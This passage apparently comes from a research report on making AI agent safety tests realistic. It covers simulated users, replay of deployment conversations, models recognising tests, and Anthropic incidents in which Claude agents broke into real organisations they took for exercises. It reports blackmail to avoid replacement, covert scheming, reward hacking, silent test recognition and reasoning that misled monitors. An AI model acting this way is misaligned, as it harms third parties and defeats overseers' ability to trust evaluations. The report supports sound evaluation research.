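Runs with UserLM have the worst raw score, but their adjusted score is the closest to that of runs with real people. Most of the failures in these runs were therefore not the agent's fault, though a tester who looked only at the raw score would have blamed the agent.

A simulated user can also spoil a test without changing the score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users keep to their role. In one example, a simulated user in a telecoms task volunteers its name at the start, so the test can no longer show whether the agent would ask for identification, even if the agent completes the task. The benchmark measures whether the simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it behaves like a person.

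Results from the same environment are not comparable if the simulated users differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reused the official release of *OSWorld 2.0*, with the same tasks, virtual machine and websites. The original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the simulated user and for the parts of the grading that needed a model. *LongHorizon-Harness* used qwen3.7-plus for both, in the same configuration as the agent under test. It also let the agent run text commands, in addition to clicking and typing. A difference between the two sets of scores could therefore come from the agent's harness, the simulated user or the grader.

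### Replaying real conversations

A company with a deployed model can use that model's past conversations as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
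3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any important ones to the list of known kinds.
5. Count how often each kind occurs, and use that rate as a forecast for the new model.
6. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

The tasks match actual use because they are taken from real conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. On prohibited content, where they could compare the two methods, replay was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

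Replay did less well against a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average, so the data did not support the team's preregistered hypothesis that it would be more accurate. Replay did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half. A forecast is most useful in these cases, although testers don't know in advance which ones they will be.

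The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same, any remaining gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without that problem the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. They mainly suspect a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the test replies and that used in production.

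Replay becomes harder when the agent uses tools, because the files and websites have changed since the original conversation. The new model cannot act on the company's live systems either, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

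Another copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the real end of a session from a simulated one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This mainly tests whether the simulation looks real, and a convincing tool reply can still be wrong. Replaying the sessions with the same model that had produced them gave stronger evidence of realism, because the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. Read-only access can also let information out through the requests themselves, a weakness METR acknowledged in permitted websites.

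Replays can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Old conversations cannot show how a model would use a tool that its predecessor never had. If the company gives its office assistant a payment tool for the first time, it has no payment sessions to replay.

### When the harness changes the result

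After the July incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that this rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Because the hacking tasks were the same, much of the behaviour depended on the program and instructions around the model.

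The figure is less precise than it sounds. Elsewhere, the same technical report attributes a drop of similar size to the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary. Neither passage gives the original rate or the number of runs. The harness and system prompt also changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop. Testing each harness with each system prompt would separate their effects. If a few sentences in the system prompt caused most of the drop, a customer who replaced them could lose most of the protection.

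A hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents. If agents attacked outside systems in 10 per cent of runs with the research harness and 0.1 per cent with the production harness, there would still be attacks in 30 of 30,000 production runs.

The research harness was still a reasonable choice for ExploitGym's original purpose of measuring the models' full ability. This measurement is useful because attackers may get past a product's filters or steal the model. To make it, evaluators should remove the safeguards but keep good tools.

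A test meant to predict how ChatGPT will behave should cover the whole product. But a model is usually deployed in more than one way. A customer may build a different harness around it, and the developer may run it for months in its own research. The harm in July came from research runs, so a reassuring test result for ChatGPT would not have protected Hugging Face. Developers therefore need a propensity test for every setup in which a model can affect something real, including their own capability tests.

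The effect of a harness can also be small. Liu and colleagues ran two models with both Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. DeepSeek V3.2 took unsafe actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks with Codex and 30.0 per cent with Claude Code, while GLM 5.1 did so in 18.6 per cent with Codex and 20.9 per cent with Claude Code. Out of 263 tasks, the differences are about nine and six tasks, in opposite directions, and could easily be chance. But both harnesses are finished products, whereas OpenAI compared a finished product with a much lighter research setup.

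### Cost, privacy, repeatability and resets

| Method | Main cost | Private data | Repeating a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copies | Building and checking each site and task | Little or none, if the records are invented | Restore a saved machine and its websites |
| Tools imitated by a model | A model call for each reply | None needed | The same request may get a different reply |
| Mock services | Writing replies for each task | None needed | The same request gets the same reply |
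| Simulated users | A model call for each message | None, unless based on real users | The user may behave differently each time |
| Replay | Access to real traffic, filtering and grading | Real conversations | The messages stay the same, but outside systems change |

Realistic tasks cost more to run because they take longer. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the most successful setup cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one attempt at all 108. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and completed 13 per cent of the tasks. Supporting a claim that serious events occur in at most 0.1 per cent of runs takes about 3,000 runs without such an event, which would cost about $217,000 at the higher price. Safety testers may therefore have to choose between using long, realistic tasks and doing enough runs to measure a rare event.

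Privacy also limits realism. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect users but remove much of the traffic that most resembles an office assistant's work. Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations. When the team tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With the public data, the method still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64 per cent of comparisons, so an outside auditor could learn something from it.

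The usual response to these costs is to start with cheap tests and move to realistic ones. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes first adding uncertainty and broken tools to a simulator, then moving selected scenarios to test copies of real applications, and finally trying limited real work under supervision, with human approval for important actions. For the office assistant, testers might run 10,000 mornings with imitated tools and rebuild the 50 most worrying ones with real mail and accounting software. This would show whether those failures also happen with real software, but it would miss failures that the imitated tools had never produced, so the testers should also rebuild some mornings on which nothing went wrong.

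Clean resets can hide behavior that depends on an assistant's memory of earlier events. A real assistant might learn that a certain manager approves everything, and stop asking her. Testers who reset the simulated office every night will never see this. They can instead let the office run for a month, save its entire state, including the assistant's memory, and start many runs from that copy. Those runs would all share one history, so the testers would need several different months before drawing conclusions about assistants in general.

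## Agents that recognise a test

An AI assistant may recognise that a simulated office is a test, even if the office has a month of saved history. The clues might be that every supplier replies within a second, or that a secret merger draft is stored with the invoices. This evaluation awareness makes the assistant look safer than it is if it guards the draft more carefully than it would in a real office.

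### Recognising, saying and acting

A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for mentions of a test would miss cases where the agent recognises the test but does not write about it. A mention alone also does not show whether suspicion affected the agent's decision. Suppose the assistant opens the email that contains the planted instruction. In one run it writes "this looks like a security test" and ignores the instruction. In another it ignores the instruction without mentioning a test, though it may have recognised one. In a third it writes the same remark but forwards the draft anyway.

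Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measure both unprompted and prompted awareness of testing in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Prompted awareness is how well it can distinguish tests from real use when asked. Unprompted awareness usually understates recognition, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Prompted awareness may overstate it, because a model that can answer the question might never have considered it during the task.

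### Measuring recognition

To measure prompted awareness, researchers collect transcripts of tests and of real use, show them to a model one at a time and ask whether each came from a test. If they ask several questions about each transcript, the share of "test" answers is that transcript's score, from 0 to 1. Researchers usually summarise these scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows how many real transcripts the model wrongly flags as it catches more tests. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real transcript, with ties counting as half.

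For example, suppose a model scores three transcripts from the simulated office at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three from a real office at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a simulated transcript with a real one. The simulated transcript scores higher in eight of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

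Asking a model about tests may itself make it more suspicious. If the question raised all six scores by 0.1, the AUROC would stay at 0.89 because the order of the scores would not change. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that it does not correct for the question raising some scores more than others.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of how well models recognise a test. According to Li and colleagues, they tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

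Li and colleagues instead chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Some did not mention tests, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world. On 746 newer transcripts, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These figures are not directly comparable with Needham's 0.83 because the transcripts and questions changed.

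The choice of questions and transcripts can matter as much as the choice of model. Needham's fixed questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, so mixing transcripts from several developers can change the ranking. GPT-5.4 almost never identified certain coding and office tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but usually did when asked about their origin. A model can apparently tell that a task came from a benchmark and still treat it as practical work.

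### What models leave unsaid

The system cards that developers publish with new models often report how many transcripts mention a test. To get this count, another model usually reads the reasoning and applies a rule. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) counts a remark only if it connects the task to being tested, so "I'll help with this task" does not qualify.

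Unprompted mentions of a test can become rarer while recognition rises. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AISI's comparison of two Claude models, which Anthropic published in a system card. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

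Outside testers may also see less of the reasoning than the developer. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with the summaries that users receive. A judge found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1 per cent of the full versions and 2.6 per cent of the summaries.

Researchers have looked for silent recognition in models' internal activity, but they rarely know which prompts a model has recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained the model to add the symbol without mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three types of method they tried for reading its internal activity consistently predicted the symbol better than chance.

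The symbol is also an imperfect label. In agent scenarios designed to tempt models into harmful acts, the original Qwen model wrote that somebody might be evaluating it in 13.5 per cent of runs, but the trained version used the symbol in only 0.2 per cent. The trained version used it much more reliably on exam questions, so the experiment does not show how well the methods would detect subtler suspicions in an agent.

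*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six openly available models. In all six, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity) could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses expressed no awareness of being tested, and the probe hardly predicted which responses would.

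The probe may also be detecting the prompt's layout rather than the model's recognition of a test. Benchmarks usually have a distinctive layout, with numbered choices or strict instructions about the answer. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the layout separately from the purpose of the prompt and found that probes responded overwhelmingly to the layout. A probe trained on exam questions could therefore miss a test written as ordinary office email.

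### Does recognition change behaviour?

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study gave models chances to take harmful actions inside fictional companies. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The blogger thezvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that the model blackmailed 55 per cent of the time when it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of the time when it concluded it was a test.

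The gap is large, but Claude's own statements determined which group each run fell into. Careful reasoning may have made Claude more likely both to notice that the scenario was artificial and to reject blackmail. Claude might also have decided against blackmail first and then mentioned a test as one more reason. In either case, changing its belief would change the outcome less than the two percentages suggest. The scenario was also rather artificial. Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, that its prompts put many important pieces of information right next to each other.

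Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing harmful behaviour in the original blackmail tests, but it is hard to know how much of that progress would carry over to a real company. Later models may have learned about the published scenarios in training. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that knowing how evaluations work can make models behave more safely, even when the models never mention a test.

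Researchers can better test whether awareness affects behaviour by changing the awareness and keeping the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in a September 2025 study of training against scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals. They added remarks about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removed them, and had the models continue. The models took fewer covert actions when the remarks were added and more when they were removed.

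Donnelly and colleagues report, however, that similar experiments by Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on answers when such remarks were added or removed in openly available reasoning models. These results are the best evidence for the objection that stated awareness does not cause the behaviour that accompanies it. On this view, "this may be a test" is often a passing remark, and the model would have acted the same way without it. Both findings may be right, because Knecht and colleagues used different models, and a model that suspects a test has more reason to change its behaviour in a test of covert action than when answering a question with a fixed answer.

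Editing the reasoning also leaves silent recognition in place. Some researchers therefore alter a model's internal activity, a method called activation steering. Heidari and colleagues compared activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. The average difference gives a direction *v*. During a run, they replace the activity *h* with

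*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength of the change and its sign determines whether the model moves towards "real" or "test". Moving three of the models towards "test" made them mention tests more often, even though the natural strength of the signal had not predicted such mentions. Their experiment did not measure whether the models behaved more safely.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, measured this. Steering changed how models behaved on safety tasks, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In some cases, recognising a test may make a model more willing to comply with a harmful request, because it infers that nobody will get hurt.

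More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing internal signals associated with tests and monitoring made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even then, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression, so recognising the test probably explains only part of its better results in these scenarios.

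Strong steering can damage a model's output in general, and Heidari and colleagues found that one model sometimes returned nothing. The steering direction may also represent more than recognition of a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a model with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. A model may therefore behave differently in a test to please the researchers, without planning to behave badly once they have gone.

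### How far recognition can bias a result

Suppose the office assistant misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs it takes for real and 1 per cent of the runs it takes for tests. If it takes 80 per cent of sandbox runs for tests, the sandbox will show misbehaviour in

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

of runs. If the assistant takes all its work in the real office for real, it will misbehave there in 10 per cent of runs, more than three times as often as the test suggested.

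The assistant may also mistake some real work for a test. Let *s* be the share of sandbox runs that it takes for tests, *f* the share of real runs that it takes for tests, *r* its rate of misbehaviour when it believes the work is real, and *t* its rate when it believes it is in a test. The sandbox then understates the real rate by

(*s* − *f*)(*r* − *t*).

If the assistant mistakes 5 per cent of real runs for tests, it misbehaves in 9.55 per cent of real runs, 6.75 percentage points more than in the sandbox. The gap disappears if the assistant is equally suspicious in both settings, or if its suspicions do not affect its behaviour. If it misbehaves more when it suspects a test, the sandbox overstates the danger.

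Testers might try to correct the result by discarding runs in which the assistant mentions a test. Suppose it suspects a test in 800 of 1,000 sandbox runs but says so in only 200. Discarding those 200 leaves 600 runs in which it suspects a test without saying so and 200 in which it does not suspect one. On average, the 600 would contain 6 cases of misbehaviour and the 200 would contain 20, a combined rate of 3.25 per cent. The correction barely improves on the original 2.8 per cent because most of the runs in which the assistant suspects a test are still included.

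If the assistant recognised 99 per cent of sandbox runs as tests, the rate measured in the sandbox would be 1.09 per cent, and only 1 run in 100 would show how it behaves when it believes the work is real. Repeating the test would be a very expensive way to get that information. The arithmetic also assumes that *r* and *t* are the same for every task. In practice, the most tempting opportunities to misbehave may also look the most like tests.

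### Making a test harder to recognise

Anthropic's Petri is a widely used tool for testing how models behave in simulated situations. A tester writes a short scenario, and an auditor model plays the users and the tools while the model under test responds. A judge model scores the transcript. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make these scenarios more realistic.

One method was to edit the scenarios by hand. The researchers added specific names and places, removed wording that implied nobody was watching, and made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. The other was a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. On Claude models, the edited scenarios reduced stated awareness by a median of 21.7 per cent, the classifier by 37.2, and both together by 47.3. If actual recognition in the office example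 also fell by 47.3 per cent, from 80 to about 42 per cent of runs, misbehaviour would appear in about 6.2 per cent of runs instead of 2.8. Anthropic expected some effect on silent recognition but had no concrete evidence of its size.

For most models, the changes made little difference to the rate of misbehaviour, which suggests that the awareness they removed was not affecting behaviour much. Several models did take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the less obvious opportunities, which a tester who saw only the scores might have mistaken for restraint.

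Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* by using the model under test as a critic. In the version they tested most widely, the auditor takes each turn as follows.

1. The auditor drafts four possible actions, such as four replies from a user.
2. A separate copy of the model under test explains what would make each draft look more like real use.
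3. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the model chooses the more realistic version. Each draft goes through this twice.
4. The four resulting versions compete in pairs, and the auditor uses the winner.

To measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, some researchers show it one transcript of each and ask which is more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time.

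| Model under test | Test chosen as more realistic: original Petri | With critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped with every model, but none came close to 50 per cent. It also pulled the auditor away from the purpose of the test. For GPT-5.5, the auditor's score for keeping to its scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. If a conversation no longer contains the temptation, the test cannot show how the model would respond to it, however realistic the conversation is.

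Greater realism also changed the results. In the original scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 often refused openly harmful requests. In the revised ones, it sometimes went along with harmful requests that a plausible colleague had hidden in routine work, even after noticing the harm. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, partly because the revised scenarios no longer left it without good alternatives. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. Because such changes also put the model in a different situation, a rise or fall in misbehaviour after them is weak evidence about test awareness.

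Testers can also give the auditor real materials, as Anthropic did with actual system prompts, tool definitions and code in tests of reward hacking (getting a high score by an unintended route). The share of comparisons in which the model judged the test more realistic rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

### Ordinary tasks, dangerous tasks and replay

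Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the task from clues in the environment, such as a tool reply that no real tool would give. Testers can fix the environment, but a request to weaken the safety training of a powerful AI model will look unusual in any environment.

To test whether models could recognise a simulation, researchers summarised real coding tasks from UK AISI and ran them again in a simulation based on Claude Code. When shown a simulated and a real session side by side, even the best model identified the simulated one only 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could tell tests of research sabotage from ordinary work, often citing the high stakes. The comparison used models from 2025 and real sessions from a single organisation, so a newer model might find clues that these missed.

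Drawing tests from real use deals with both kinds of clue, at least for tasks that people already give to models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared replayed ChatGPT conversations with real ones and with conventional tests. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript, it recognised at least 98.9 per cent of every kind of conventional test, often from obvious clues such as exam questions. It misclassified 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests. Models said they suspected an alignment test in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and in between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of alignment tests. For replayed conversations, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

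In that comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A new model would have to continue conversations that an older model began, and might notice the difference. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how realistic a conversation looked after they rewrote up to nine of its last messages.

Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a compromise for situations too rare to turn up in replays. It replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. The history is real, but the agent may still recognise the last request as a test.

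### Will better models always detect the sandbox?

Some researchers doubt that testers can keep ahead of the models. The argument has four premises.

1. A sandbox always differs from real use in some way that the agent can observe.
2. More capable models are better at noticing such differences.
3. Testers cannot remove the differences as quickly as models learn to notice them.
4. A model that recognises a test behaves differently.

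If all four are true, good behaviour in a sandbox will become weaker and weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it.

Most simulations differ observably from real use, but the difference can be small, and its size limits how accurately any agent can tell the two apart. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probability of any set of observations in the sandbox and the probability of the same set in real use. If an agent is equally likely to be in either, no method can tell which one it is in more than (1 + *d*)/2 of the time. For example, if 10 per cent of sandbox runs contain a clue that never occurs in real use, and the runs are otherwise identical to real use, then *d* is 0.1 and the best possible accuracy is 55 per cent. A more intelligent model cannot do better, because nothing distinguishes the other 90 per cent of sandbox runs from real use.

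This limit is less reassuring for long tasks. If each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing such a clue, 45 per cent of 30-step runs will contain at least one, and the best possible accuracy rises to about 73 per cent. A model has far fewer chances to notice a clue when it writes one reply in a replayed conversation than when it works through a simulated month in an office.

Dangerous tasks are a harder case because they are rare in real use, so even a well-simulated one may make a model suspect a test. But the model may be just as suspicious when such a task is real. Souly and colleagues argue that if tests and real use contained the same mix of tasks, the tasks would cause about as much suspicion in both, and the tests would still be representative. In the formula for bias, *s* and *f* would then be nearly equal. This does not help with a model that misbehaves only when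 it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. Such a model might behave well in thousands of tests and most real work, then do serious harm the one time it is sure it is not being tested.

There is good evidence for the second premise. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that awareness increased with size among openly available models. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the original Petri tests more realistic than real use 66 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the larger Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.7. The clues that models rely on may also change with size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied models with up to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. If the shift in its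 title continues in larger models, removing exam-like formatting will become less effective.

It is less certain whether testers can keep up. They can use the newer models too, and critique by the model under test became more effective as Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computing power for it. But their results on the latest models started from a very low level. Even when they copied the opening request of a real coding session, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the simulated session more realistic than the original less than 20 per cent of the time, so testers are currently behind on long agent tasks. Using the model under test as a critic also gives it some influence over the test, which a deceptive model could exploit. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

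The fourth premise has the weakest support as a general claim. The blackmail and covert-action results suggest that recognising a test can greatly change an agent's behaviour, but other experiments found little effect, or effects in different directions. Testers therefore need to measure the effect for each model and each kind of behaviour. Even if it is small in today's models, it may be larger in later ones.

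A model that hid bad intentions throughout a series of tests would also have to act on its suspicion that it was being tested without revealing that suspicion. Redwood Research suggests measuring the abilities this would require, such as noticing what a monitor looks for and planning a deception without exposing it in the written reasoning. If a model lacked those abilities, its good behaviour would be better evidence of its intentions, even when it knew about the test. But a model with those abilities might hide them from testers.

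## Agents that take the real world for a simulation

An agent can also mistake a real system for part of a test. This is more dangerous than recognising a test, which makes the score misleading, because the agent may attack a real company. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had attacked real organisations during its security tests, in several cases after concluding that they were still in an exercise.

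### Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company described three of the incidents:

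- Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve an exercise against an invented company. In four separate runs it found a real company with nearly the same name and broke into its systems.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the invented company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database.
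- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for a replacement and broke into another organisation's system.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

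OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had attacked a real website in Irregular's environment, also because an invented target shared a name with a real one, so the mistake is not unique to Claude. Testers could prevent such coincidences by using web addresses that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for this purpose, but an agent would immediately recognise such an address as a sign of a test. Testers could avoid giving this clue by registering the invented company's address themselves.

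### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems that it can reach. If, for example, Claude had found a working connection in only 600 of those runs, the rate among them would be 1 in 100.

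The review also missed some runs. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found another set from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic says this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

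Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four are too few to show that the search rarely misses one. A search with an independent one-in-three chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 20 per cent of the time.

### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been following an instruction to attack a target, and its written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as part of the exercise. By Anthropic's account, the company had given the models false information, which they had "arguably reasonably" treated as true.

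By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. The company still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

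Some of the models were wrong about what was real, and others about what they were allowed to attack. Mythos 5 and the research model concluded that the internet around them was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it also assumed that outside machines were part of the exercise.

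Anthropic's most striking evidence of bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool reply from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the replies to be from real systems, while in the original run the model identified such evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. But this comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would have had some reason to interpret the replies differently.

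The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is better evidence. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. This fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. Signs that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout, so a fair reading of them should have led the model to acknowledge the risk more often.

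Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. An Anthropic monitor that read transcripts after a run flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Removing the reasoning does not always help, though. In the research model's run, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Testers could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm.

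METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers in such investigations to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, and to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was about the use of AI in research and was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The account here of the models' motives is therefore Anthropic's own, although the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check part of it.

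### Editing the evidence and running the model again

Asking a model why it acted as it did is unreliable, so Anthropic also changed what the models had seen and checked whether they behaved differently, a method it calls resampling.

1. Researchers choose a point in the transcript, usually shortly before a harmful action, and cut off everything after it.
2. They edit something that the model had just read or written. For example, they add details to a server's reply that only a real server would give.
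3. The model continues many times from both the edited and the original version. In longer continuations another model imitates the tools, so nothing reaches a real system.
4. A grader model checks whether each continuation contains the harmful action, and the researchers compare the rates.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of continuations instead of about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45% |
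| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the server was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It stopped in none of the continuations, compared with 5.5% originally |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It always stopped |
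| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It engaged with the company's system in about 67%, compared with 69% originally |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | It engaged in about 23%, and almost always only read information |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It never engaged |

Signs that the target was real showed up in what Mythos 5 wrote but had little effect on its actions. It proceeded even when it acknowledged that the target might be real, which is the strongest evidence of recklessness. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behavior, but evidence that it lacked permission did.

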